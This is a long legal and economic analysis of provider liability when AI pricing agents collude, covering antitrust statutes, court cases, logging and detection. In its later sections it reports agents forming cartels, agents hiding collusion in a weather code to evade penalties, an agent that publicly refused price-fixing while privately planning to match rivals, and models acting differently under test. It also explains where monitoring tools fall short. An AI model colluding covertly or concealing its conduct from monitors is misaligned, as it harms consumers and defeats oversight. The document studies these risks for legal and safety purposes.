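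If a court applied the same reasoning to the milk deal, the dairy would probably lose. The model provider knew about the deal but did not encourage it, and its model has many lawful uses. The dairy could reply that an internet provider only carries what its subscribers choose to send, whereas here the model wrote the offers. That difference is important and may affect other claims, such as negligence, but it does not show that anyone at the model provider wanted the supermarkets to fix the price of milk.

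*Cox* does not directly govern antitrust cases, but the majority relied on a broader principle. It cited *Central Bank of Denver* (1994), a securities case, for the point that Congress normally says so when it wants to make people liable for helping others break the law. The Sherman Act bans conspiracies but has no separate provision that lets victims sue those who merely help. It is therefore doubtful that a private plaintiff can bring an antitrust claim for aiding and abetting. Prosecutors have more scope, because a general federal statute covers people who aid any federal crime, and price-fixing can be one.

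Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox was not liable but would have left more room for claims against helpers. She relied on two earlier decisions about aiding and abetting. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack sued social media companies that had hosted the group's posts. The Supreme Court held that a helper is liable only if it consciously and culpably takes part in a wrong to make it succeed. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the companies gave ISIS any special treatment or intended to aid the attack.

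Mexico lost a similar case, *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which it accused American gun makers of helping dealers who supplied drug cartels. The justices accepted that the makers knew some illegal sales took place. But the makers sold through independent distributors, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers knew which dealers were responsible. Because Mexico did not identify specific illegal sales, it needed to allege "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", and it had not.

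Sotomayor argued that a court can sometimes infer intent from very specific knowledge. Someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, can be liable even without wanting the shooting to happen. Cox lacked that kind of knowledge because a notice identified a household's connection but not whether the parents, a child or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password had shared the music.

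On this view, the dairy would have a better argument than the music companies did. It named three companies in its letter and gave the dates and wording of their agents' messages, and the provider can match each company to an account. But Sotomayor also wrote that supplying an ordinary service is not inherently culpable and that indifference is not enough. The dairy would have to persuade a court that serving the companies for six more months, knowing these details, amounted to more than indifference. Only two justices adopted this approach, in a case about a different statute.

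### What kind of notice would be enough

Since a letter cannot create an agreement, notice changes the provider's position much less in the light-bulb example than in the milk example:

| What the provider learns | EU law | US law |
|---|---|---|
| Models sometimes form cartels in experiments | Weak evidence of awareness | Not enough |
| Four shops' agents respond to one another and keep prices high | No agreement to assist | No agreement to assist |
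| Three named chains' agents have agreed to limit the milk price | Aware, but an ordinary service may not count as a contribution | Aware, but probably without the necessary intent |
| The same, and the provider's staff help to enforce the deal | Probably liable | Probably liable as a conspirator |

In the light-bulb example, price records alone would not prove an agreement. The consumer group would also need evidence such as instructions from the shop owners telling their agents to keep to a price the owners had agreed on. There would then be an agreement that the provider could be accused of assisting, and its position would be closer to the one in the milk example.

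The dairy's letter is useful because it includes the messages. If the dairy had written only that three supermarkets had rejected the same price rise, it would have described behaviour that could be independent. The letter should also show that the deal is still in force, since the provider cannot assist a deal that has ended. It should reach someone who can investigate, as the dispute over unread messages in *Eturas* suggests.

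Even a detailed letter may be wrong. A supplier that dislikes its customers' terms has a reason to accuse them of collusion, and a chain could lose its purchasing system if the provider closed its account over a false complaint. The provider needs time to ask the chains for an explanation and, if its contracts allow, to compare the messages with its own records. None of these decisions sets a deadline for investigating. Six months without any investigation would be hard to defend in Europe, where an authority could argue from the delay that the provider had chosen to accept the risk.

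A notice to the provider is less effective if customers get their agents through a vendor. Suppose the supermarkets had bought their purchasing agents from a vendor that used a single account for all its customers. The provider would know the chains' names from the letter but could not tell which requests were theirs. Like the gun makers, it would be supplying an independent middleman with both lawful and unlawful customers. The dairy could also write to the vendor, which would know which agents belonged to the three chains and could switch off their messages without affecting other customers.

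## Liability for supplying the tool: pricing-algorithm statutes, agency, negligence and defect

A provider that knew nothing of its customers' collusion could still face a claim over the product it sold them. The most direct threat is AB 325, a California statute in force since January 1, 2026. It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's 1907 antitrust law, and applies to pricing in any industry.

The statute is about "common pricing algorithms". The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 325* (2025) defines these as any methodology, including software, that two or more persons use and that draws on "competitor data" to recommend, set or otherwise influence a price or a commercial term such as output.

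### Does the definition cover a general model?

In the separate-deployments case, four light-bulb shops run their own agents on one model, and each agent reads the other shops' public prices. The definition fits them as follows:

| Words in the statute | The light-bulb shops |
|---|---|
| "any methodology" | Software counts, but the methodology could be the model or each shop's whole agent |
| "used by two or more persons" | True of the model, but not of any one shop's agent |
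| "uses competitor data" | Probably, because the agents read rivals' prices |
| "recommend … or otherwise influence" | Yes |
| "a price or commercial term" | Yes |

The main doubt is therefore what the methodology is. A shop could argue that its agent is its own tool because the shop wrote the instructions and chose the data. The bill's history supports this argument. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), the bill targeted a single algorithm that makes recommendations to several firms, not separate products that use the same data. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of the final version, adds that businesses with their own proprietary pricing tools "remain unaffected".

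A plaintiff could reply that the same model turns rivals' prices into a recommendation in all four shops. Many shops type rivals' prices into Excel, and nobody thinks that makes Excel a common pricing algorithm. But a shop writes its own Excel formula, while much of the judgement in an agent's recommendation comes from the model. The more detailed a shop's instructions are, the more its agent looks like a proprietary tool. Four shops that each wrote only "maximise long-run profit" would have a weaker argument that their agents are proprietary.

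The "competitor data" requirement is less of an obstacle to liability. The statute does not define the term or limit it to confidential data, and according to the California Legislature's analysis, the bill applies to both public and private data. In *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, Cary, Nyong'o and Byrne (2026) still expect defendants to argue that using public data should not make them liable.

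The provider can argue that its model contains no current prices and uses competitor data only when a customer adds some. A plaintiff might respond that the model learned from web pages full of old prices. That response is too broad, because it would treat every use of a language model to set a price as a use of competitor data.

If the model is a common pricing algorithm, the provider almost certainly distributes it. Under the statute, distribution includes "selling, licensing, providing access to, or otherwise making available by any means". Paid access fits those words, and publishing a model's weights probably does too. It is less clear whether the provider distributes the algorithm in the pooled-data case, where the vendor distributes the hotels' pricing application and the provider supplies only a component.

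The definition also covers buyers, because a "price" is any money given in payment for a product or service, including wages. The definition could therefore cover the supermarket chains' milk agents in the messaging case, as well as agents that set pay for competing employers.

### An agreement or coercion

Meeting this definition does not break the law. AB 325 created two offences, one based on conspiracy and one on coercion.

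The conspiracy offence consists of using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement that already violates the Cartwright Act. Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, in *AB 325 and SB 763*, summarise the change as "same prohibited conduct, new lower pleading standard". If the light-bulb shops have no agreement, neither they nor their provider commit this offence, even if the model meets the definition of a common pricing algorithm.

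In the messaging case, the chains may have used the model as part of a conspiracy. The argument that the provider distributed it as part of one is weaker, because the provider was selling the same model to everybody before the agents made their deal. The natural reading is that a distributor must have joined the conspiracy, as under federal law.

An older part of the Cartwright Act might help the dairy more. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, a complaint may state that the accused "aided and assisted in carrying out" a conspiracy's purposes. The Sherman Act has no such wording, so a provider that kept serving the chains after the dairy's letter could face more risk in California. But the provision concerns what a complaint must contain, and a court might decide that it does not make assistance a separate wrong.

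A person commits the coercion offence by using or distributing a common pricing algorithm while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price or term. According to Pillsbury, a law firm, the offence does not require a conspiracy. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) notes that the statute does not define "coerce". The California Senate Judiciary Committee took it to mean imposing negative consequences on someone who rejects the price, such as a financial penalty, a lost benefit or a lower place in search results.

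Suppose the vendor in the pooled-data case charges a hotel $50 each time the hotel overrides a recommended rate. The vendor could be liable for this financial penalty even if the hotels had no understanding with one another. The claim is much weaker if the vendor only sends the hotel's owner a monthly count of overrides. Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) warns that the offence might also cover "give-to-get" deals, in which a firm must supply its own data to receive the industry's. That reading seems too broad, because such a deal pressures the firm to share data, not to charge a particular price.

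A foundation model provider that charges for usage has little reason to coerce anyone into adopting its model's prices. The risk of coercion would be real if the provider also ran an online marketplace and hid the listings of sellers who rejected those prices.

A broader draft from June 2025 would have made a firm liable for using a common pricing algorithm if the firm knew or should have known that it was taking part in a price-fixing scheme, but the final statute omits this test. According to the California Assembly Democratic Caucus's *California Legislature Passes AB 325* (2025), Senate amendments made clear that liability applies only when somebody forces a business to follow the algorithm. That is true of the coercion offence, but the conspiracy offence also covers firms that follow it willingly.

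### An easier first step for plaintiffs

AB 325 also changed what a Cartwright Act complaint must contain. The alleged facts must make an agreement plausible, but they need not tend "to exclude the possibility of independent action". The California Senate Judiciary Committee wanted to stop California judges from following federal judges in demanding plus factors at the pleading stage.

It is unclear how much easier this makes a lawsuit. Cary and colleagues expect defendants to argue that little has changed, since a federal complaint also has to make an agreement plausible. If the light-bulb shops' customers alleged only that all four shops used one model and charged $1.80, a judge could still find tacit collusion the more likely explanation. Pillsbury explains that a plaintiff must still meet the stricter test later, before trial, by producing evidence that tends to exclude independent action.

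The early stage matters because a plaintiff whose case survives it can demand documents. Shoppers cannot see the shops' instructions to their agents, and those instructions might contain evidence of an agreement. A provider could also have to hand over its logs and test results, at considerable expense, even if it eventually won.

A companion statute, SB 763, increased the maximum criminal fine for a company from $1 million to $6 million, or twice the gain or loss if that is greater, and introduced civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Private plaintiffs can claim triple damages, even from a company they never dealt with directly.

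### The petrol-station lawsuit

Three California drivers filed an early test of the new law in federal court in Sacramento on June 22, 2026. In *Joel Casciani, Paola Hartman, and Crystal Turnbough vs. Knowledge Support Systems, Inc* (Economides), they are suing Knowledge Support Systems, which does business as Kalibrate and sells software that sets fuel prices. They are also suing Marathon, 7-Eleven and its subsidiary Speedway, EG America, BP, TravelCenters, Walmart and Sam's Club, Circle K, Albertsons, some related companies and ten station operators they could not yet identify. Together the named companies have more than 1,700 stations, about a tenth of the state's total, according to the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims AI helped drive up California gas prices* (2026).

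The drivers allege that stations give Kalibrate confidential costs and sales volumes, and that its software uses this data to set prices for competing stations. A station can override the software, but Kalibrate allegedly says in its marketing that customers leave as much as 90 percent of their pricing decisions to it. One brochure gave the example of a station that sells 2.2 percent less fuel and earns $587 more a week.

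The most damaging allegation is that Kalibrate's software has a menu where a station can choose to start or follow a "restoration", a sharp price increase that nearly all the stations in an area make at about the same time. A general model has no such menu, so even if Kalibrate had built its product on a general model, the allegation would concern Kalibrate's design and not the model provider's.

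Kalibrate has said that each customer's prices are "exclusively based on data entered by that individual customer". The drivers say Kalibrate's advertising contradicts this. If Kalibrate is right, the drivers will lose their best evidence of an agreement, as hotel guests could in the Atlantic City case. The software might still be a common pricing algorithm, because rivals' public prices could count as competitor data, but the drivers would need other evidence of an agreement.

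The alleged overcharge is about 6 cents a gallon on average and up to 30 cents where many stations use the software. If the defendants' stations sell a tenth of the 13.4 billion gallons sold in California each year, 6 cents a gallon comes to about $80 million. But Economides bases the per-gallon estimates on the study of German petrol stations, not on a measurement of the software's effect in California. Transport Topics' *Lawsuit Says Gas Stations Used AI to Set California Prices* reports different figures of up to 22 cents for petrol and 33 cents for diesel.

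The evidence from California is thinner. Prices at one Albertsons station allegedly rose by 3 to 4 cents after it adopted the software. The margin at stations under Marathon's ARCO brand rose from roughly 37 cents a gallon in 2021 to as much as 67 cents in 2022. But the drivers themselves say Marathon had licensed the software since at least 2020, so something else may explain the jump. A study using Harrington's test, which checks whether prices rose as more stations in each area signed up, would be more persuasive.

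The number of stations outside the alleged scheme also matters. In the areas listed in the complaint, the defendants control between 26 and 41 percent of the stations. In Victorville, they control 17 of 52. The other 35 could undercut them, unless those stations also use Kalibrate or match the defendants' price increases.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*, the drivers rely only on the Cartwright Act, which lets them avoid directly contesting *Gibson*, the Las Vegas decision that binds federal courts in California on the Sherman Act. They allege a conspiracy, not coercion. They also seek damages from June 2022, more than three years before AB 325 took effect, so they argue that the statute only confirmed what was already illegal.

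The companies had some warning of the new rules, which a state regulator, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, quoted in a November 2025 letter to the industry, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025). The suit is still at an early stage, and one of the first disputes may be whether the easier pleading rule applies, since Paul, Weiss expects defendants in federal court to argue for the stricter federal standard.

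### New York's rental law

New York's law covers a narrower market but is stricter. Since December 2025, it has forbidden residential landlords to set or adjust rents on the recommendation of software that combines data from several landlords. It was the first statewide ban of this kind, according to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication. Foley & Lardner's *How Companies Can Roll With NY's New Algorithmic Pricing Rules* (2025) says that private plaintiffs may be able to claim triple damages.

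RealPage, the rent-software vendor, sued New York's attorney general in November 2025 to block the law. It argues that a rent recommendation is speech protected by the First Amendment, as Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) explains. The attorney general replied that the law regulates anticompetitive conduct and that landlords who use such recommendations form a hub-and-spoke arrangement, according to MLex's *New York AG files reply supporting dismissal of RealPage's challenge* (2026).

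A federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked enforcement of New York's rent software law and called RealPage "marginally" likely to succeed on its speech claim, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The injunction covers only part of the law, and RealPage opposes the attorney general's request that the judge reconsider it, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

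The dispute matters to model providers because a model's price suggestion is also written advice. If RealPage ultimately wins, a state would struggle to defend an outright ban on general models suggesting prices. AB 325 should be easier to defend because it punishes conspiracy or coercion, and the First Amendment has never protected agreements to fix prices.

### Agency

Without a special statute, plaintiffs must rely on ordinary rules about when one party is liable for another's acts. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley is using agency law against Workday, a software vendor. He applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every company turned him down. He alleges that the software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities.

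In July 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco let a job applicant's discrimination suit against Workday proceed on the theory that the company was an agent of the employers using its software. The employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday by letting its software reject some applicants and recommend others. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over across the country to join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

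The pricing vendor in the pooled-data case resembles Workday because the hotels have delegated a traditional management task to it, but this does not make the vendor liable. The employment statutes that Mobley relies on expressly cover an employer's agents, and an employer can violate them alone by rejecting applicants for an unlawful reason. Price fixing requires more than one hotel, so a hotel's delegation of its pricing does not by itself create a violation for which the vendor could be liable.

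The agency theory is even weaker against a foundation model provider. A legal agent agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. The provider has agreed to supply a service on standard terms, not to manage anybody's prices. Agency also usually makes the client liable for the agent's wrongs, so treating the provider as the light-bulb shops' agent could make the shops liable but would not help a shopper who wanted to sue the provider.

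### Negligence and purely financial loss

A plaintiff can bring a negligence claim without proving a conspiracy, but must show that the provider owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused a loss. But a shopper who pays an inflated $1.80 for a light bulb has lost only money, and American courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial loss in negligence.

The *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) show how strict this rule is. A leak at a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes for months, and local shops that lost customers sued the gas company. The California Supreme Court accepted that such losses can be serious, but held that the shops could not recover them because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The court saw no sensible way to limit liability if every business that lost trade could sue. Overcharges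 raise the same problem, since one model may influence millions of prices.

Courts make exceptions. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue its landlord's contractor for income it lost because the contractor took too long to renovate the premises. The work was clearly going to affect the restaurant, and the loss was easy to foresee.

The dairy could try to use this exception in the notice case. Suppose it sells the three chains $10 million of milk a year and would have got a five percent rise without their agents' deal. If it gets two percent instead, it loses $300,000 a year, or $150,000 during the six months after its letter. The provider knew who would lose the money and why. But unlike the contractor, whose work affected the restaurant, the provider never undertook work meant to affect the dairy. The dairy's claim is stronger than the shoppers'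 but still doubtful.

If the four shops' tacit collusion is lawful, a negligence award to the shoppers would make the provider pay for prices that the shops were free to charge. A court would probably see such an award as a way around the limits of antitrust law. AB 316, the California statute that bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, does not solve this problem, because it removes a defence without creating a duty.

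### Is a tendency to collude a defect?

Product liability offers another route, since a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design even if it was careful. Under one American test, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided a foreseeable risk. It was long unclear whether software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a claim over a teenager's death to proceed on the basis that the Character.AI chatbot app was a product.

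Proposing cartels by message is the strongest candidate for a defect in an agent. No lawful customer needs that behaviour, researchers can measure it, and a safer design exists. In Andon Labs' simulations, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected collusion where its predecessor had formed cartels. The comparison suggests that the provider could have addressed the problem, although an earlier model is not defective just because a later one is better.

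A model that keeps prices high without exchanging messages is much harder to call defective. In Lee's experiment, Claude agents captured most of the monopoly gain when they competed only with each other, but none of it when they competed with GPT agents. The high price depended on which models were in the market, and no provider controls which models its customers' rivals use.

It is also unclear what the alternative design would be. A pricing agent that cut its price whenever doing so could win a sale would be good for shoppers but might ruin the shop that bought it. The agent is also supposed to respond to rivals' prices, since that is how shops compete. A provider can train a model to refuse an agreement, but it is much harder to specify how far above cost the model should be allowed to set a lawful price.

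Even a clear defect would not get the shopper's 47 cents back, because American product liability generally covers injuries and damage to other property, not purely financial loss. The defect argument is more useful to a deployer. If a supermarket chain had to pay the dairy damages because of its agent's deal, it might claim that the agent was unfit for the purpose it was sold for, though that claim would depend on the contract.

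### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law settles the American doubt about whether software is a product, but it leads to the same result. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies from December 9, 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of data. The preamble states that purely financial loss does not by itself trigger liability.

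A shopper could claim for a carpet burned by an exploding light bulb, but not for the 47 cents that a defective pricing model had added to the bulb's price. The dairy could not claim at all, because it is a company and has lost only income.

The directive does not rule out other claims. A separate directive from 2014 entitles victims of a cartel to full compensation, including for overcharges, but they must first show a breach of competition law. National negligence rules vary. French law, for example, has no general bar on recovering purely financial loss, so a claim by a French buyer might get further than one by a Californian. The French buyer would still have to prove that the provider was at fault and caused the higher price.

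### What contracts can and cannot shift

Suppose the provider's terms forbid price-fixing, limit its liability to one year's fees and require each customer to cover any claim that arises from misuse. A light-bulb shop that spends $10 a month on the model could recover at most $120 from the provider if its agent caused the shop legal trouble. A court would often enforce such a limit between two businesses.

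The shopper and the dairy never signed those terms, so the limit does not bind them. A usage policy cannot take away their claims either, though it may help the provider show it did not intend a cartel.

The promise to cover claims, called an indemnity, does not reduce what the provider owes a victim, but it lets the provider ask the customer for the money back. If a court ordered the provider to pay the dairy $450,000, three times its six-month loss, the provider could seek that amount from the supermarket chains. An indemnity from a small shop would be worth little, because the shop might go bankrupt before paying.

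California's Civil Code also limits what an indemnity can cover. A promise to indemnify someone for a future act is void if that person knows, when acting, that the act is unlawful. Before the dairy's letter arrived, the chains' indemnity might have protected the provider against a claim it had no reason to expect. After that, if serving the chains was unlawful and the provider knew it, the provider would have to bear the loss itself.

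Deployers also face difficulty shifting liability to providers. Providers commonly promise to protect business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but those promises may not cover liability for a cartel, and courts may not let a deployer pass on a fine. In *Safeway Stores v Twigger* (2010), the English Court of Appeal refused to let a supermarket chain recover a competition penalty over dairy prices from the directors and employees it blamed, because the penalty was for the company's own breach. An English court could likewise refuse to let a chain recover a penalty from the provider of the model behind its purchasing agent.

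## What a provider can see and prevent across deployments

If all four light-bulb shops send their requests to one provider, its servers process information from the whole market. How each shop bought access to the model determines how much of that information the provider's staff could examine later.

### Access and visibility

A shop that buys access directly on standard terms, connecting its software to the model through an application programming interface (API), leaves the provider about a month of records. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company normally deletes what API customers send and receive within 30 days. OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default. Thirty days of records would cover 30 decisions by a shop that changes its price once a day and 8,640 by one that reprices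 every five minutes.

The shop could instead buy the same model from a cloud company. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that Amazon is responsible for processing the customer's data on Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic is responsible on another Amazon service, Claude Platform on AWS. Two rival shops could therefore both use Claude through Amazon while Anthropic held records for only one of them. Google Cloud has a similar pair of services.

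Some customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider does not store prompts or responses once it has replied. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, models that label possible violations of its rules, and may keep flagged conversations for up to two years. These exceptions help only if a classifier detects the problem, so the supermarkets' milk deal may leave no record with the provider if no classifier is designed to detect price-fixing.

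A provider with zero retention also cannot detect attacks that become visible only across many requests. Anthropic has therefore required 30 days of retention for its most capable models since June 2026, on every platform that offers them, according to *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Many banks and other regulated firms found this difficult to accept. In response, Anthropic lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage, as described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Anthropic's software checks the records and sends any alerts to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read the records.

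OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity.

These systems can help a bank find out whether a thief is using its password, but they are poorly suited to cartel cases because the customer who receives the alert may be profiting from the conduct. An alert about the milk deal would go to the three supermarket chains, not to the dairy.

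| How the deployer gets the model | Who holds the prompts and responses | What the provider could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Directly, on standard terms | The provider, usually for up to 30 days | Stored records, within its own access rules |
| Through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own service | The cloud company, if it keeps them | Little or nothing directly |
| Under a zero-retention contract | The deployer, if it keeps them | Classifier results and flagged conversations |
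| With storage that the customer controls | The deployer | At most, limited information about alerts |
| By downloading the weights | The deployer, if it keeps them | Nothing |

An application vendor that serves all six hotels may send their requests from a single account. Anthropic lets a business register profiles of its own customers. These profiles contain no prompts or responses, but they might show that the vendor's customers are six hotels in one resort. Without them, the provider may be unable to tell the hotels apart.

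### What providers look for now

Providers already compare accounts to find some kinds of misuse. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system Anthropic built for this. A model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title for each group. An analyst can then browse the groups without reading the conversations.

In one investigation, Anthropic used Clio to find many accounts asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke its rules, but the accounts were working together to abuse the service, so Anthropic removed them. The light-bulb shops present a similar problem because each shop's requests look harmless alone.

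For its published research on how people use Claude, Anthropic excluded business customers and dropped groups with too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output, gives a group with fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove. In safety investigations, Anthropic keeps small groups and can trace a group back to its accounts. Those investigations have included some business customers that use the API directly, but not certain trusted organisations with zero-retention contracts.

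Clio would still be a weak detector of collusion. It groups conversations by topic, so a group called "set retail prices" might contain thousands of honest shops alongside four that are colluding. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour and cannot observe what happens outside the conversation. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since they estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

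The more recent announcements from Anthropic and OpenAI do not mention price-fixing or other anticompetitive conduct. In September 2026, Anthropic reported attempted misuse ranging from fraud to cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively on their own. Its new safeguards look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen passwords. OpenAI's examples include people who coordinate across accounts to get around its safeguards and agents that continue after a user tells them to stop.

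Adding a classifier for collusion might not be hard. Anthropic builds its classifiers from Claude models that it has fine-tuned or given special instructions, and a provider could similarly instruct a model to flag messages that propose a minimum price or a division of customers. This classifier might catch the supermarkets' agents, but it would miss the light-bulb agents, which never send a message.

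### What detecting collusion would require

A provider first has to know which of its customers compete, and their requests may show this. In Lee's experiment, every firm's request included the same table of recent prices for all four firms, so the provider could have used software to match the accounts without knowing the firms' names. Real shops would check one another's websites at different times and track different products, but their tables would probably still overlap. In the pooled-data case, the provider would need the vendor's help to identify the hotels.

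In the messaging case, the provider would also have to read what the agents wrote and connect messages from different customers' accounts. This is harder if the agents disguise their messages. Ghaemi's *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets* describes agents that developed a weather code after researchers penalised them for colluding openly. "Sunny" meant holding prices, and "rain" meant a temporary cut. Keyword filters missed the code, and researchers could uncover it only by comparing the messages with later prices.

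To recognise collusion among the light-bulb shops, the provider must estimate the competitive price. Lee could calculate it because he knew every firm's cost and the demand formula, but a provider would have to estimate both. With a cost of $1.00 per bulb, the formula gives a competitive price of $1.33. If the true cost were $1.48, the competitive price would be $1.80, which is what the shops charge. A provider that saw the $1.00 wholesale price in a shop's instructions but missed 48 cents of packaging and delivery would mistake ordinary competition for collusion.

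The provider could learn more by testing how an agent reacts to a rival's price. If it still had a shop's request, it could run the request again with the rival's price changed from $1.80 to $1.60. An agent that was only reasoning like its rivals might keep the same price, while one that was adjusting to them might follow the cut. An economist with only the shops' public prices could not run this test. But the provider's contracts might not allow the test, and even a clear reaction would not show that the shops had agreed on anything.

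### The limits of statistical tests

Matching bids, like those of the two antique dealers who share a model, are even harder to detect because each bidder's own record looks normal. Xu and colleagues prove that a test of a single bidder's record cannot do better than chance. If the test wrongly flags 5 percent of honest dealers, it will also flag only 5 percent of dealers whose bids match, no matter how many auctions the record covers.

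In simulated auctions where two of eight bidders always matched, a set of six tests on one bidder's record flagged 2 percent of cases after 20,000 auctions. A test that compared pairs of bidders caught the matching reliably. The proof assumes that whatever pushes bids up or down changes independently from one auction to the next. If a model tended to bid high for several weeks in a row, each bidder's own record would contain a suspicious run of high bids.

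A provider that serves both dealers is well placed to compare them if it has kept the records. It needs more shared auctions to detect a weaker correlation. Under a rule that Xu and colleagues derived from their simulations, it would need about 3,400 to have an even chance of detecting a correlation of 0.053, the average they measured between agents on the same model. Agents that bid every few minutes could reach that number in weeks, but agents that bid weekly would take about 65 years.

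The calculation assumes that honest bidders bid independently, which is often false. On Ethereum, a blockchain, companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have them added. Xu and colleagues examined 77,684 bids from 39 builders over 24 days of these auctions. Even after allowing for public information, many builders' bids rose and fell together.

Some of this similarity had a lawful explanation, since one company may bid under several names. Xu and colleagues removed the pairs they could trace to one company. To wrongly flag no more than 5 percent of the remaining pairs, a test would have needed a correlation threshold of 0.81. When they also removed pairs that submitted bids at similar times, the threshold fell to 0.50. That is still more than nine times the correlation of 0.053 between agents on the same model, so the test would miss a typical pair of those agents.

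A longer record makes it possible to measure the similarity between a pair more precisely, but it does not explain the similarity. Among 55 pairs with long shared records, Xu and colleagues compared small samples of auctions with samples thirty times larger. In the larger samples, the correlation that chance alone could produce fell from 0.15 to 0.03, but the level exceeded by the most similar 5 percent of pairs fell only from 0.91 to 0.89.

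The comparison between 0.053 and 0.50 is only a warning about what could happen in other markets. Ethereum builders do not use language models to bid, and light-bulb shops or antique dealers may have much less in common than builders do. Xu and colleagues also could not confirm that all the remaining pairs were honest, and if some were colluding, the threshold for honest bidders would be lower.

Xu and colleagues suggest counting how many independent decision-makers a market has, instead of trying to separate collusion from lawful similarity. In one day's Ethereum data, the 40 bidding names looked about as competitive as 15 equal-sized bidders. After the researchers grouped names that belonged to the same company, the market looked more like four or five. A model provider could similarly count how many sellers in a market use its model. The count would not prove anything, because sellers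 that share a model don't behave like a single company, but it could help an authority decide where to look.

### Testing and training a model before release

Even a provider that cannot detect collusion among its customers may be able to make it less likely. The main measures differ widely in how much they would help:

| Measure | Pooled-data case | Separate-deployments case | Messaging case | Notice case |
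|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Little | Some | A lot | Helps the provider check the complaint |
| Training against collusion | Little | Uncertain | A lot | Some, in a later version |
| Written rules alone | Little | Little | Little | Some, as grounds for action |
| Keeping customers' data apart | Little, if the vendor pools it | Some | Little | Little |
| Warnings and suspension | Some, against the vendor | Little | A lot, if the provider detects the deal | A lot for milk, doubtful for light bulbs |

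Testing is practical because models differ so much in their tendency to collude, and it can also be cheap. The Claude agents' 44,000 replies in Lee's experiment cost about $25 at list prices, excluding the charge for processing the requests. Testing a stronger model that reasons at length would cost more, but still very little compared with training it.

A useful test has to include other providers' models. Markets with DeepSeek's agents were far more collusive when Gemini agents also took part, and DeepSeek would have missed this if it had tested only its own model. A provider should also test agents that can exchange messages, since a model that prices competitively without communicating may still propose a cartel when it can. Good test results don't guarantee good behavior in deployment, because models may behave differently when they infer that they are being tested, a problem that *Institutional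 AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) discusses.

Training has the clearest role in the messaging case. The improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 suggests that a provider can reduce this behaviour without making the model useless for business. But the provider should check prices as well as messages, because the Claude Fable 5 agent that refused to fix prices while privately planning to match its competitors would have passed a test of its messages alone.

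It is less clear what to train the light-bulb agents to do, because a shop needs an agent that responds to its rivals' prices without starting pointless price wars.

Xu and colleagues suggest raising the sampling temperature to make agents' outputs more random, since the link between same-model bids almost disappeared at temperatures of 0.6 and above. This could help the seller of the antique clock, but it probably wouldn't help the light-bulb shoppers. All of Lee's agents ran at their providers' default temperature of 1.0, and the Claude agents still kept prices high. Randomness makes agents less likely to choose the same number by accident, but it doesn't stop them from settling on a high price after seeing what their rivals charge.

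### Rules with and without enforcement

The simplest measure is to tell agents not to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested whether this works in a simulated market with two firms and two products. Each firm had an agent that decided how much of each product to make in every round. The agents could not send messages, but they could collude by dividing the market, with each firm largely leaving one product to the other.

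The researchers compared three versions of the market. In the first, the agents tried to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also banned collusion and market division. In the third, a separate program monitored the firms' output and punished signs of collusion. The researchers ran each version 90 times with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in same-model and mixed-model pairs.

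Collusion was scored from 0 to 4 by how far the firms specialised and dominated their products, compared with what competition would produce:

| | No rule | Written ban | Outside enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

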